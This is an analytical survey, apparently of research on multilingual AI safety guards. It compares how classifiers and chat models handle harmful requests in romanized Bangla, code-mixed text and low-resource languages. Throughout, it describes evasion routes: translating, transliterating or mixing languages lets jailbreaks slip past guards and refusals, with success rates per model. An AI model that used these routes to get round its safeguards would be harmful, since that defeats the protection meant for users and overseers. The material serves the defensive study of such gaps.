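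A filter based on the model's own classifications does little, whatever form the text takes. Kabir and colleagues calculated that compliance would fall by only about five points if each model refused whatever it had itself classified as "Harmful" or "Severe". In Bangla script, Claude Haiku 4.5 complied less often without any filter than the other five models did with this filter.

### Training on one form and testing on another

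Kabir and colleagues tested whether a guard trained on Bangla script can handle romanized text. They trained their own classifier four times, once on each of the three forms of text alone and once on all three together. They started from MuRIL, a 237-million-parameter model that Google had trained on text in Indian languages. The scores are macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the four labels, on a scale from 0 to 100.

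| Tested on | Trained on Bangla script | Trained on code-mixed | Trained on romanized | Trained on all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bangla script | 87.2 | 81.2 | 44.7 | 87.8 |
| Code-mixed | 76.3 | 85.9 | 34.6 | 88.3 |
| Romanized | 39.4 | 42.9 | 80.2 | 84.4 |

The classifier trained on Bangla script scores 87.2 on prompts in that script and 39.4 on the same prompts in Latin letters. It labels 43% of the romanized prompts correctly, not much better than the 34% it would get by labeling every prompt "Safe". MuRIL, the model it is built on, had already been trained on pairs of texts in native script and Latin letters. That training evidently wasn't enough for the classifier to apply what it had learned about harm in Bangla script to romanized prompts.

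Training on code-mixed prompts doesn't help much with romanized text either, although most of those prompts contain English words in Latin letters. The classifier has to be trained on Bangla words in Latin letters. Training on romanized text alone gives a score of 80.2 on romanized text, and adding the other two forms raises this by four points. Training on all three forms used three times as many examples, though they were the same 7,172 requests in different forms.

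Kabir and colleagues conclude that stable performance requires romanized data plus at least one of the other forms. Their experiment supports the need for romanized data, but they report no classifier trained on just two forms, so it is unclear whether the third is also needed.

Each result also comes from a single training run. Another run could easily change a score by a point, so the full version's 0.6-point gain in Bangla script means little. Such variation couldn't plausibly explain a 48-point gap.

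The full classifier misses at most 1.0% of the unsafe prompts in any form, while the three existing guards miss between 30% and 63%. This comparison favors BanglaShield because its training prompts came from the same six datasets as the test prompts, with the same labelling rules and romanization software. A prompt's source also largely predicts whether it is harmless. Most of the harmless prompts are customer complaints, and three of the six sources contain no harmless prompts. A classifier that called every customer complaint harmless and everything else unsafe would be correct on 94% of the test prompts. BanglaShield's accuracy on the four labels also varies by source. In Bangla script, it is 78% for prompts from LinguaSafe, the largest source in the test set, and 92% for those from XSafety.

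The same weakness affects the transfer experiment. The classifier may have learned to recognize the wording of particular datasets, which would be useless once every word was spelled differently. A classifier that had learned more about meaning might transfer better. But PolyGuard and IndicGuard could not have learned this collection's quirks, and their detection of "Severe" prompts still falls about as much as one would expect if they, too, had learned mostly from native script.

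### Software romanization and human spelling

Nobody checked the romanized prompts by hand. One translation model produced all of them, so their spelling is probably more uniform than that of real users. Guards could therefore do better or worse on real prompts than these results suggest. A guard trained on some romanized Bangla from the web might do better on spellings that people actually use. But people spell the same word in several ways, and BanglaShield's own classifier was trained only on the translation model's spelling, so it might do worse.

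Romanization also appears to lower performance on text written by people. *Adapting Small Language Models to Romanized Nepali* (2026) cites a study of real triage messages in six Indian languages, in which F1 was 5 to 12 points lower on romanized text than on native script. The study didn't test safety classification, and the loss is smaller than the 19 points of macro-F1 that PolyGuard and IndicGuard lose when classifying the romanized prompts as safe or unsafe.

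The choice of romanization scheme seems to matter less. *5-Dialects-BN* (2026), a study of language models on Bangla dialects, tried three schemes and found a loss with each. Converting the text back to Bangla script before the model read it recovered almost none of the loss. The converter applied fixed rules and got 14 to 21% of the characters wrong, so the models were reading badly misspelled Bangla. The study treats the failure as proof that romanization destroys information, but a converter that used context to choose between possible words might do better.

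The code-mixed prompts are even less natural. Software swapped individual words without regard to grammar, and people who mix languages often write the whole sentence in Latin letters. According to the annotators in *Can Large Language Models Understand, Reason About, and Generate Code-Switched Text?* (2026), this is the dominant way to mix Hindi and English in informal messages. BanglaShield has no prompts that are both romanized and mixed, so the small effect of code-mixing in its results doesn't show that guards handle this style well. The same study tested language models on mixed questions in Bangla, Hindi, Marathi and Urdu, and found no consistent difference in how well they understood native script and Latin letters. If that holds for guards, poor comprehension can't fully explain why romanization hurts their performance.

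In BanglaShield, the six language models lost 1.8 to 2.6 points of macro-F1 whether the inserted words were English, Hindi or Urdu. Replacing more words didn't increase the loss, but the replacement rate varied too little to show the effect of heavy mixing.

### Up to ten languages in one prompt

*Code-Switching Red-Teaming* (Yoo, Yang and Lee, 2024) tests much heavier mixing. It uses 315 prompts from MultiJail, which exists in English and nine other languages. GPT-4o combined the ten versions of each prompt into a single text. The resulting set, CSRT, has about eight languages per prompt, and a fifth of its tokens are English.

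When Kumar and colleagues introduced PolyGuard, they tested it and other guards on essentially the same requests in English, in separate translations (MultiJail) and in a mixture of languages (CSRT). The scores are F1, again out of 100.

| Guard | English | Other languages, separately | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 2 | 77.5 | 62.4 | 65.9 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 79.7 | 78.1 | 79.8 |
| MD Judge | 91.2 | 38.5 | 50.0 |
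| DuoGuard | 89.2 | 41.8 | 52.8 |
| OpenAI's moderation service | 82.8 | 66.9 | 74.2 |
| Google's moderation service | 83.1 | 80.9 | 82.2 |
| PolyGuard | 94.1 | 86.4 | 88.6 |

Kumar and colleagues seem to have swapped two columns in DuoGuard's row, which makes it look as if mixing languages had no effect. Its mixed-language score therefore needs correcting. Their results for MultiJail show which figures belong to English.

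Llama Guard 2 scores 77.52 in English and 65.88 on the mixed prompts, while Llama Guard 3 scores 79.66 and 79.83. Meta added training data in other languages between the two versions, which is the most likely explanation for the improvement, although the base model also changed. Google's service also scores about the same on both sets of prompts.

Every guard in the table does better on the mixed prompts than on the separate translations. Their low scores therefore appear to come from the languages themselves rather than the mixing, and the English words left in a mixed prompt seem to help. Kumar and colleagues found the same order for most guards on a second dataset, with scores highest on English, lower on mixed text and lowest on translations. Perspective API, a toxicity filter, is an exception in CSRT, scoring 45.4 on the separate translations and 32.5 on the mixture.

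BanglaShield's results are consistent with this. Its code-mixed prompts keep most of their Bangla words in the usual script, and the guards' performance drops only a little. Romanization changes how every word is written, and the performance of PolyGuard and IndicGuard drops far more. This may be because a guard needs only a few familiar words to recognize a harmful request.

In CSRT, the drop in F1 understates how many more harmful prompts the guard models miss when languages are mixed. If Llama Guard 2 flagged no harmless prompts, its F1 scores correspond to a recall of 63% in English and 49% on the mixed prompts, so its miss rate rose from 37% to 51%. Under the same assumption, MD Judge's miss rate rose from 16% to 67%.

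The set is small and its prompts come from collections of harmful requests, so it can't give a useful false-positive rate. Llama Guard 3 might have kept its score by flagging unfamiliar text more readily, as it does with romanized Bangla. The guard's false-positive rate on BanglaShield is some evidence against this, at 1.0% for both Bangla-script and code-mixed prompts. GPT-4o supplied the labels for CSRT, and Kumar and colleagues ran each test once. Their two English scores for Llama Guard 3 on the same requests differ by 0.26 points, which is more than the guard's apparent gain from mixing languages.

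### A contrary result in Urdu

*Unseen Harm* (Kara-Isitt, Khosla and Swift, 2026) seems to show that romanized Urdu is easier for language models to judge than Urdu in its native script. Five general-purpose models labelled each social media post as hateful, offensive or normal, then translated it into English and labelled the translation. The label changed for 15.9% of posts with Gemini 2.5 Flash, the lowest share, and 31.6% with a small Qwen model, the highest.

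Most of these label changes are not cases where a model missed harm. GPT-4o changed its label for 18.0% of the posts, but it judged only 2.4% harmful in English and normal in the original. The Qwen model did so for 9.9%. The remaining changes include posts that a model called hateful in one version and offensive in the other, and posts that it flagged only in Urdu.

For all five models, labels changed least for the romanized posts and for those that mixed romanized Urdu with English. Kara-Isitt and colleagues suggest that Latin-script Urdu shares more words and tokens with English than Urdu in its usual Nastaliq script does. They call the pattern suggestive because it rests on one dataset for each form.

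The result doesn't contradict BanglaShield, because it measures consistency, meaning whether a model gives a post and its translation the same label, even if that label is wrong. A model that misreads a romanized insult as harmless will probably also translate it as harmless, and then label both versions "normal". In BanglaShield, Command A+ labeled 92% of the romanized prompts "Safe", and a model that labels most posts the same way could look very consistent.

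The translations also affect the result. Kara-Isitt and colleagues repeated part of the test with two outside translation systems. The three largest models changed 12.0 to 15.2% of their labels with Google Translate and 19.2 to 24.8% with NLLB. A difference in translation quality between scripts could therefore make the models' labels less consistent in one script than in another, even if the models detect hate equally well in both.

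The posts also differ between the two scripts. The mixed-language set was made to study emotions, not hate speech, and may contain fewer borderline posts whose labels could flip. To compare the scripts fairly, a tester would need the same Urdu posts in Nastaliq and in Latin letters, with labels from Urdu readers, and would have to count missed harm and false alarms in each script.

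## How models represent the same request in different languages

A guard model splits a text into tokens and turns each token into a list of numbers. A stack of layers then combines these lists into a representation of the whole text, and the last layer turns that into a score. A change of language can cause a miss at any of these stages. Researchers have proposed four main causes:

- The tokenizer splits words in some languages and scripts into many small pieces that mean little on their own.
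- The base model saw little text in the language during pretraining, so it represents that language poorly.
- Most of the attack examples in the fine-tuning data are in English, so the guard learns what an English attack looks like.
- Scores come out lower or higher in another language, while the threshold stays the same.

Researchers have tested the effects of training data and the threshold by changing each one, and the effect of pretraining by comparing different base models. The claim that token splitting also contributes is still mostly an inference. These causes are hard to separate because they tend to occur together. A language with little text on the web usually has few whole words in a tokenizer's vocabulary and few attack examples in the training data.

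### Training on English attacks alone

Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct test in *One Jailbreak, Many Tongues*. They took 300 jailbreaks and 300 harmless prompts in English and set 60 of these aside for testing. They trained several models on the other 540, first in English alone and then with translations into ten languages: Bangla, Burmese, Gujarati, Javanese, Malayalam, Marathi, Swahili, Tamil, Telugu and Urdu. The test set contains the 60 held-out prompts in all 11 languages, for a total of 330 attacks and 330 harmless texts. The false-positive rates in the table are calculated from the published precision and recall.

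| Model | Recall, English training | Recall, with translations | False-positive rate, English training | False-positive rate, with translations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 14% | 68% | 11% | 6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 40% | 90% | 9% | 2% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 35% | 35% | 12% | 20% |
| Qwen3 14B | 36% | 94% | 14% | 3% |
| DeBERTa | 47% | 97% | 2% | 3% |
| MLJailDe | 11% | 97% | 0.3% | 0.3% |

Translated examples raise recall by 50 points or more in five of the six models, and in four of them the false-positive rate falls or stays the same, so a looser threshold can't explain their gains. The translations also made the training set about six times as large, but they are versions of the same 540 prompts, so the extra languages probably matter more than the extra volume. Jiang and colleagues suspect that the exception, Qwen2.5, had pretraining data that included too little text in these languages,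 though a failed training run would produce the same result.

Translation can break an attack, so the training data was filtered. A language model translated each prompt three times and translated the results back into English, and another check removed inaccurate versions. A translated jailbreak also had to draw a harmful answer from a model. Based on the published percentages, about 970 of the 2,700 possible jailbreak translations passed, compared with 1,960 of 2,700 for harmless prompts. Many machine-translated attacks in other test sets may therefore not work, although some of the English originals may not have worked either. The filter mainly reduced false alarms. Without it, recall was slightly higher, at 98.5%, but the false-positive rate was about 5%.

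The comparison also includes Prompt Guard 2 86M, which has rarely been tested independently on other languages. It caught 53% of the attacks, with a false-positive rate of about 3%. Only 30 of the 330 attacks are in English, so its overall recall across the other ten languages must be between 48% and 58%. None of those ten languages is on Meta's list, and Prompt Guard 2, unlike the models in the table, was not trained on this collection.

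### Pulling jailbreaks together across languages

Jiang and colleagues attribute the failures after English training to how the models represent prompts internally. They plotted the representations with t-SNE, which reduces long lists of numbers to points on a plane while trying to keep close neighbours together. In the four large language models trained on English alone, the prompts formed 11 clusters, one for each language. A Tamil jailbreak in such a plot is closer to harmless Tamil prompts than to its English version.

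MLJailDe, their own detector, adds a training objective meant to undo this. It measures how close two prompts are by cosine similarity, which is 1 when their lists of numbers point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. For a prompt i and another prompt p with the same label, the penalty is

−log(e^(s(i,p)/0.1) ÷ Σ e^(s(i,j)/0.1)),

where s is the similarity and the sum runs over all the other prompts j in the training batch. Suppose a batch contains an English jailbreak, a Swahili jailbreak and a harmless English prompt. The English jailbreak has a similarity of 0.5 to the Swahili one and 0.6 to the harmless prompt, so the penalty is 1.31. If training changes these similarities to 0.8 and 0.3, the penalty drops below 0.01. The full objective gives this penalty a weight of 0.55 and an ordinary classification loss a weight of 0.45.

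Jiang and colleagues describe the result as clustering by intention, but the objective uses only the labels "jailbreak" and "harmless", so it pulls together any two jailbreaks, whatever the request. When they tried pulling together only translations of the same prompt, recall reached 100% but precision fell noticeably.

It is unclear how much the clustering adds. MLJailDe's headline F1 of 0.985 is the best of five runs, which averaged 0.973. Plain DeBERTa trained on the same translations scored 0.968, so the gain may be only 0.005 and could be chance. When trained only on English, MLJailDe did much worse than plain DeBERTa, catching 35 of the 330 attacks. If those included all 30 English attacks, it caught only five in the other ten languages. Separate language clusters may accompany poor detection without causing it, since a classifier can ignore the part of a representation that encodes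 the language.

Jiang and colleagues then left one language at a time out of the training data and tested the detector on it. Recall was 100% in Urdu and Javanese, between 93% and 97% in seven other languages, and 83% in Burmese. F1 averaged 0.971, and it stayed above 0.958 when they left out six languages at once. Each language has only 30 test attacks, so one miss lowers recall by 3.3 points, and even a perfect result is compatible with a true recall of about 90%.

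### What pretraining and token splitting might explain

MLJailDe does surprisingly well in these left-out languages, given that Microsoft pretrained its base model, the standard DeBERTa, on English. The detector caught 93% of the Telugu attacks without training on any Telugu examples. It may rely partly on features that survive translation, such as length, layout, punctuation and names left in Latin letters. Jiang and colleagues report that the average item in their speed test has 1,526 tokens, although the detector reads at most 512. If the jailbreaks in this collection are typically longer than the harmless prompts, length alone would distinguish many of them in any language.

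Replacing DeBERTa with its multilingual version, mDeBERTa, raised recall from 97.3% to 100%, so multilingual pretraining made little difference once the training data included translations. It could matter more when all the attack examples are in English, but the comparison doesn't cover that case. The gap in AUC between Meta's two Prompt Guard 2 models also suggests a larger effect, but the models differ in size too.

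If a tokenizer splits a Burmese sentence into three times as many tokens as the same sentence in English, a guard with a 512-token limit can fit only a third as much text in each window. An attack near the end of a document may then fall outside the window unless the developer scans the document in pieces.

Splitting may also make a text harder to understand, but this is less certain. In BanglaShield's training experiment, a classifier trained on Bangla script failed on romanized text. Splitting could explain the failure, because romanization breaks familiar words into unfamiliar pieces. A lack of romanized attack examples could explain it equally well, and adding such examples solved most of the problem without changing the tokenizer. To isolate the effect of token splitting, researchers would have to change the tokenizer while keeping the pretraining text and attack examples the same.

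### OmniGuard and the layer where translations meet

If a model already represents translations alike somewhere inside, a guard could read that layer instead of learning each language separately. Verma, Hines and colleagues (2025), in *OMNIGUARD*, built a content guard on this idea. It is a small classifier attached to the protected model, in this case Llama 3.3 70B. They built it in four steps:

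1. They ran sentences from a parallel collection through the model in 53 languages, plus 20 artificial encodings of English, and recorded the output of every layer, averaged over the tokens.
2. For each layer, they calculated the average cosine similarity between English sentences and their translations. From this they subtracted the average similarity between English sentences and translations of other sentences. They call the difference the U-Score.
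3. They picked the layer with the highest U-Score in the natural languages, which was layer 57 of 81.
4. They took 2,800 labelled prompts, half of them harmful, and translated them. They then trained a small neural network to predict the label from layer 57, using 37 of the 73 languages and encodings.

The subtraction in the second step matters because some layers place all sentences close together. In an invented example, a layer with an average similarity of 0.90 for translations and 0.85 for unrelated sentences has a U-Score of only 0.05. A layer with 0.70 and 0.30 scores 0.40, so it separates translations from unrelated sentences much better.

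The classifier's accuracy clearly depended on the layer used. Averaged over four test sets, it was 73% with layer 57, 68% with layer 75, 64% with layer 10 and 59% with the last layer. The labelled prompts were the same each time, so the difference must come from the representation. Middle layers may also be better for reasons other than their U-Score, and four layers are too few to show that accuracy rises with the U-Score.

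Verma and colleagues state in their abstract that OmniGuard improves accuracy by 11.57% over the strongest baseline. This figure is OmniGuard's average lead over PolyGuard on 13 benchmarks, in percentage points. But Aegis-Defensive, another guard in the comparison, has a higher average than PolyGuard, and OmniGuard leads Aegis-Defensive by only about 5 points. Much of the lead over PolyGuard also comes from the artificial encodings, which the averages include.

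| Guard | High-resource languages | Low-resource languages | Artificial encodings |
|---|---|---|---|
| OmniGuard | 88% | 86% | 73% |
| Aegis-Defensive | 88% | 76% | 83% |
| PolyGuard | 94% | 79% | 21% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 82% | 76% | 25% |
| WildGuard | 81% | 44% | 17% |

PolyGuard beats OmniGuard by 6 points in high-resource languages but trails it by 6 in low-resource ones. OmniGuard's accuracy barely falls between the two groups, as one would expect if layer 57 represents translations of the same request similarly. On languages and encodings it wasn't trained on, OmniGuard averaged 82%, compared with 75% for a version of PolyGuard fine-tuned on the same 37 languages and encodings as OmniGuard.

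These accuracy figures are a poor measure of false alarms. One baseline that flagged almost nothing scored close to zero on nine of the 13 benchmarks, so those nine must consist almost entirely of harmful texts, which makes accuracy on them a measure of recall. The baseline scored between 39% and 50% on the other four, which evidently contain many harmless texts. On all four, PolyGuard beats OmniGuard by 1.5 to 3 points. OmniGuard's lead therefore reflects higher recall, and part of it may come from flagging text more readily.

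Verma and colleagues also asked Llama 3.3 70B to classify the sentiment of film reviews in each language. OmniGuard generally did better in languages where the model classified the reviews accurately, which suggests that the model's understanding of the language matters, but this correlation doesn't test the effect of pretraining. In some languages, the model's sentiment accuracy was close to guessing, but OmniGuard's accuracy on harmful prompts was fairly high. A tendency to flag unfamiliar text would also produce this pattern.

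OmniGuard adds only 0.04 seconds in the speed test because the protected model has to process the prompt anyway. It needs access to the model's internal layers, so developers who can reach a model only through a company's API can't use it.

### Comparing a prompt with known attacks

A filter that uses a semantic codebook needs no training. Alanova and colleagues built their codebook by using BGE-M3, a multilingual embedding model, to turn 13,811 known English attacks into lists of numbers. The filter blocks a new prompt if its cosine similarity to the closest attack in the codebook reaches a threshold. If the embedding model places translations close together, an English codebook should also catch attacks in Russian or Arabic.

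They tested this on four English collections and Google Translate translations of them. A separate portion of the first collection supplied the codebook. The first two collections consist mainly of prompt injections and jailbreaks that follow familiar templates. The other two, JailbreakBench and Aegis 2.0, contain more varied harmful requests. The table gives the AUC for each language, followed by recall with a separate threshold that keeps false positives to about 1%.

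| Collection | English | Russian | Chinese | Arabic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt-injection-safety | 0.83, 26% | 0.81, 22% | 0.79, 23% | 0.78, 21% |
| Safe-guard-prompt-injection | 0.99, 92% | 0.99, 85% | 0.99, 88% | 0.98, 82% |
| JailbreakBench | 0.72, 23% | 0.69, 18% | 0.70, 21% | 0.70, 21% |
| Aegis 2.0 | 0.62, 3% | 0.63, 6% | 0.62, 5% | 0.61, 6% |

Alanova and colleagues also report lower AUCs, around 0.85 to 0.88, for the translated versions of the second collection. These are too low to be consistent with the paper's detection rates, so the table uses the higher AUCs.

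Recall depends far more on the type of text than on the language. It is 82% or higher in every language in the second collection, but 6% or lower in Aegis 2.0, even in English. A harmful request that follows no known template has no close match in the codebook, and a harmless question on the same subject may be just as similar to an attack. When that happens, similarity can't separate the two, and a better translation wouldn't help. None of the four languages is low-resource, so the small losses between languages may be larger for Swahili or Burmese.

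An embedding model can also fail in a single language. With multilingual-e5-large as the embedding model, the AUC on Aegis 2.0 falls from 0.63 in English to 0.51 in Chinese, which is barely better than guessing. BGE-M3 shows no such drop on the same translations, so the cause must be how multilingual-e5-large represents Chinese.

Translation also shifts the codebook filter's scores. In one test on the first collection, apparently with a single threshold for all languages, the filter flagged 98% of attacks and 80% of harmless texts in English, compared with 83% and 46% in Arabic. Both rates fell because translated prompts, harmful or not, are less similar to the English codebook. When Alanova and colleagues instead chose the best overall threshold for each language, recall was 78% in English and 77% in Arabic, but the false-positive rate was 28% in English and 37% in Arabic. Changing the threshold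 cannot fix this gap, because the scores separate attacks from harmless texts less well in Arabic.

They nevertheless propose a single threshold of 0.66 for every language, chosen to keep false positives near 1%. According to their detailed results, that threshold would flag at least a third of the harmless JailbreakBench prompts in Chinese and Arabic. The English threshold needed for a 1% false-positive rate ranges from 0.68 to 0.81 across the four collections. Within a collection, the threshold needed for the translations differs from the English one by at most 0.08. Changing the kind of text can therefore shift the required threshold more than changing the language does.

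Alanova and colleagues also report that the filter prevented 96% of successful attacks from the first collection. It can't have run at a 1% false-positive rate in that test, because at that rate it catches only about a quarter of those attacks. In one Russian test it blocked 492 of 500 attacks, which implies a much looser threshold that probably also blocked many legitimate users.

### Harm that a model represents but does not refuse

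Guards and chat models both have to recognize harmful requests, so studies of chat models' refusals offer some indirect evidence about guards. In *Minionese*, Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra (2026) examined the answers and internal representations of three chat models with seven or eight billion parameters: Llama 3.1, Qwen2.5 and Aya Expanse. They wrote a harmless counterpart with the same structure and length for each of 385 harmful English prompts, then produced translated, code-mixed and transliterated versions in 18 languages, plus versions that had been machine-translated repeatedly. They grouped the languages into four tiers by the amount of available training text.

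Under plain translation, the share of harmful prompts that Llama did not refuse rose from about 8% in the highest tier to over 70% in the lower two. All three models changed most sharply between the second tier, which includes Arabic and Korean, and the third, which includes Hindi and Swahili. Repeated machine translation raised the rate further in some languages, for instance from 14% to 51% for Korean on Aya. The effect of code-mixing varied less across the tiers.

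Transliteration gave the most extreme results. Aya failed to refuse 98% of the romanized Korean prompts, while the failure rate for romanized Yoruba and Scottish Gaelic was zero on both Aya and Qwen. Ifebi and colleagues conclude that the effect depends on the script. But Yoruba and Scottish Gaelic already use Latin letters, so romanizing them should change little. Qwen's failure rate in Scottish Gaelic still fell from 90% for ordinary translations to zero for romanized ones, which suggests a fault in the data or the scoring.

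The high rates are also uncertain because Ifebi and colleagues counted every coherent answer that wasn't a refusal as a successful attack. They judged coherence by an answer's language, characters and length, not by whether it addressed the request. A model that misread a romanized prompt and wrote about something else would count as having complied.

Linear probes are simple classifiers, trained here to tell harmful from harmless prompts using a layer's output. For translations in the first three tiers, the probes' AUC was at least 0.85 from the early layers onward, even in third-tier languages where the models often complied with harmful requests. The models' internal states therefore contained enough information to recognize many of the harmful requests they answered. In Yoruba and Zulu, the AUC fell close to chance in the later layers, so the distinction between harmful and harmless prompts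 was largely missing there.

Ifebi and colleagues connect this to a "refusal direction", the difference between a model's average internal states for English prompts it refuses and those it answers. On their account, a model refuses when a prompt's representation extends far enough along this direction. Third-tier prompts often don't extend far enough, even when the probes can identify them as harmful. The patterns that mark harm in other languages also differ from the English ones, by an angle of 40 to 65 degrees in the highest tier and 85 to 90 degrees, almost perpendicular, in the lowest. These angles are hard to interpret without a comparison between probes trained on different English samples, which might also differ somewhat.

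The explanation is weaker for romanized and code-mixed text. The published probe results cover plain translations, so they don't directly show that romanization destroys the representation of harm or that code-mixing makes it harder for the model to identify the language. Ifebi and colleagues acknowledge that they found only a correlation between representation and behaviour. To test whether one causes the other, they would need to alter the model's internal state directly and see whether it then refuses.

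They did not test whether a guard could detect these prompts. A fine-tuned guard is more like the probe than the chat model, because it is also trained to separate harmful from harmless text. But the probes had training examples in each language, which most guards lack. The high AUC in Hindi or Swahili suggests that a guard built on one of these models could learn to recognize harmful requests in those languages from suitable examples. For Yoruba and Zulu, the base model may need more training first.

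## Whether the protected model follows what the guard misses

A missed attack does harm only if the protected model understands and follows it. Most of the evidence on whether models do so comes from tests that send harmful requests to a language model without a separate guard. Companies that offer a model online may run their own filters, so a refusal in such a test doesn't always come from the model itself. Published success rates for translated requests range from under 1% to 96%, largely because testers chose, translated and scored the requests differently.

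### The first tests, in 2023

In *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4*, Yong, Menghini and Bach translated 520 harmful English requests into 12 languages with Google Translate, sent them to GPT-4, translated the answers back into English and labelled them by hand. GPT-4 complied with fewer than 1% of the requests in English and 53% in Zulu.

The best-known figure in "Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4" is a 79% success rate, which counts an attack as successful if the request works in at least one of Zulu, Scottish Gaelic, Hmong and Guarani. The average for a single language was about 35%. The higher figure is closer to the real risk, since attackers can retry, but the lower one is the right comparison for later papers that report an average over languages.

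Attackers didn't need to know the languages, because Google's translation service covered 77 low-resource languages and charged two US cents per 1,000 characters. Yong and colleagues also found that GPT-4 handled these languages well enough to produce harmful content in them, although earlier work had shown that language models perform worse in such languages.

*Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) introduced MultiJail, a set of harmful requests in ten languages that several guard tests have since used. The researchers sent the requests to ChatGPT and GPT-4, both alone and with a known jailbreak instruction. Alone, the translated requests drew unsafe answers from ChatGPT 10.2% of the time on average, and requests in low-resource languages were about three times as likely to do so as those in high-resource languages. With the jailbreak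 instruction, the rate was 81% for ChatGPT and 41% for GPT-4. Human translators prepared MultiJail, but machine translations of the plain requests worked at least as well, drawing unsafe answers 11.2% of the time on average.

### Plain translation on newer models

In *Multilingual Jailbreaking of LLMs Using Low-Resource Languages*, Marx and Dunaiski (2026) repeated the plain test on seven newer models, including GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Claude 3.5 Haiku. They translated MultiJail's English requests into Afrikaans, Swahili, Xhosa and Zulu and kept the 47 with the best translations. DeepSeek gave harmful answers to 17.4% of the requests in Zulu and 13.0% in Swahili. No other model exceeded 10% in any language.

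Marx and Dunaiski conclude that simple translation has become mostly ineffective, comparing their results with an 83% rate for an older ChatGPT in Swahili. But that rate appears to come from Deng and colleagues' test with an added jailbreak instruction. ChatGPT's average on plain requests in 2023 was about 10%, so the comparison greatly overstates the improvement.

*A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) has a similar problem. In its small test, Llama 3.1 8B gave no unsafe answers to 75 English requests but 35 unsafe answers (9.3%) to the 375 translations of those requests into Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog. The paper contrasts this rate with GPT-4's 79% and describes the drop as consistent with two more years of safety training. However, GPT-4's single-language average of 35% is a fairer baseline, and Llama 3.1 came out less than a year after the GPT-4 test. The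 model, the requests and most of the languages also differed.

Larger differences appear between models tested in the same way. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) reports how often translated attacks from the WildGuard test set succeeded against several open models. The table shows some of the results, in percent. Apertus is a Swiss model, and Olmo comes from the Allen Institute for AI.

| Model | English | Chinese | Arabic | Bengali | Albanian | Amharic |
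|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 27B | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| gpt-oss | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Gemma 31B | 1.6 | 6.8 | 3.0 | 3.7 | 2.5 | 3.7 |
| Olmo 32B | 4.1 | 7.5 | 11.5 | 15.6 | 17.6 | 3.9 |
| Apertus 70B | 4.3 | 15.5 | 7.9 | 10.8 | 19.5 | 9.0 |
| Llama 70B | 11.9 | 12.2 | 10.9 | 6.8 | 5.1 | 5.0 |

Qwen and gpt-oss refuse nearly everything in every language shown. If a guard protecting one of them missed half of these requests in Bengali, few of the missed requests would get a harmful answer. Olmo is about four times as vulnerable in Albanian as in English, while Llama is less than half as vulnerable in Albanian as in English. The amount of text available in a language doesn't predict these results well. Gemma does worst in Chinese, and Olmo is slightly safer in Amharic than in English.

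The Amharic figures should be read with caution because the percentages cover only the answers that could be scored. Apertus 70B gets stuck repeating itself on most Amharic prompts, so its 9.0% comes from an unrepresentative minority of its answers.

### What testers count as success

*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) shows how much an attack's measured success rate can depend on the scoring method. The paper tests eight kinds of attack on three open models. Attacks in low-resource languages succeeded 96.0% of the time under keyword matching, which counts any answer without a stock refusal phrase as a success. The rate was 2.7% when a Qwen3 model judged the answers using the instructions from StrongREJECT, a stricter scoring scheme.

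Neither a refusal in Zulu nor gibberish contains an English refusal phrase, so a keyword test can count both as successful attacks. A judge model can instead undercount successful attacks when it fails to detect harmful advice in a language it handles poorly, but that is unlikely to explain a gap of 93 points.

The choice between counting compliance and counting harm may matter almost as much. *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found that Llama 3.1 8B complied with 82.9% of 572 harmful requests in Yoruba. In *A Translational Note*, the same model gave unsafe answers to at most 8 of 75 Yoruba requests. The two teams used different requests, which probably explains some of the gap. But a model can also comply without saying anything harmful, for instance by giving vague or mistaken advice.

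Translating the answers for a judge adds another source of error. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026), a test of ten models that can look up web pages, compares the labels given to the same answers before and after translation. In a sample of 163 answers to requests in Igbo, 31 changed from safe to harmful and 14 from harmful to safe, which raised the share labelled harmful from 46.6% to 57.1%.

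A low attack success rate can also be misleading, because a model that doesn't understand a request may look safe. *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (2026) describes a test of six models on 400 requests in English, Yoruba and Nigerian Pidgin. People labelled the answers for harmfulness, helpfulness and comprehension. Attacks succeeded more often in the two African languages than in English. When answers were safe, especially in Yoruba, it was often because the model had failed to engage with the request. A later version of such a model that understands Yoruba better might therefore be more dangerous unless its developer also improves its refusals.

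### Requests in 78 low-resource languages

Migone (2026), in *Global Security Blind Spots*, tested ten widely used models in English and 78 low-resource languages. The paper's bypass rate is the share of requests answered safely in English that get an unsafe answer in translation. Model averages ranged from 21.9% to 44.4%.

Counting only the requests that a model answers safely in English separates the effect of translation from the model's general weakness, but it also hides cases where translation makes the model safer. For example, a model might give unsafe answers to 30 of 100 requests in English. If translation makes the answers to 16 of the other 70 unsafe, the bypass rate is 23%. But if it also makes the answers to 18 of the original 30 safe, the model gives 28 unsafe answers in the second language, two fewer than in English.

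Chance can also raise a bypass rate. A model that gives an unsafe answer to any request one time in five, whatever the language, has a bypass rate of 20% even though translation has no effect on it. Nguyen and colleagues found that a model that refuses a request at first can give an unsafe answer when asked repeatedly. Sending the same requests in English a second time would show how much of a bypass rate comes from chance.

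Bypasses are concentrated in certain language families, and the pattern is broadly the same for all ten models. Welo Data's *The Hidden Flaw in LLM Safety* (2025), apparently an earlier edition of the study, found that the odds of an unsafe answer were 60 to 90% higher in the Niger-Congo family, which includes Swahili, Yoruba and Zulu, and in the Nilo-Saharan family than in low-resource Indo-European languages. If 25% of answers in the Indo-European languages were unsafe, those odds would mean about 35 to 39% were unsafe in the other two families. Basic word order made no meaningful difference, and Welo Data suspects that the amount of training data matters more. The company, which promoted Migone's talk on the research, is part of the translation business Welocalize and has a commercial interest in showing that languages need separate testing.

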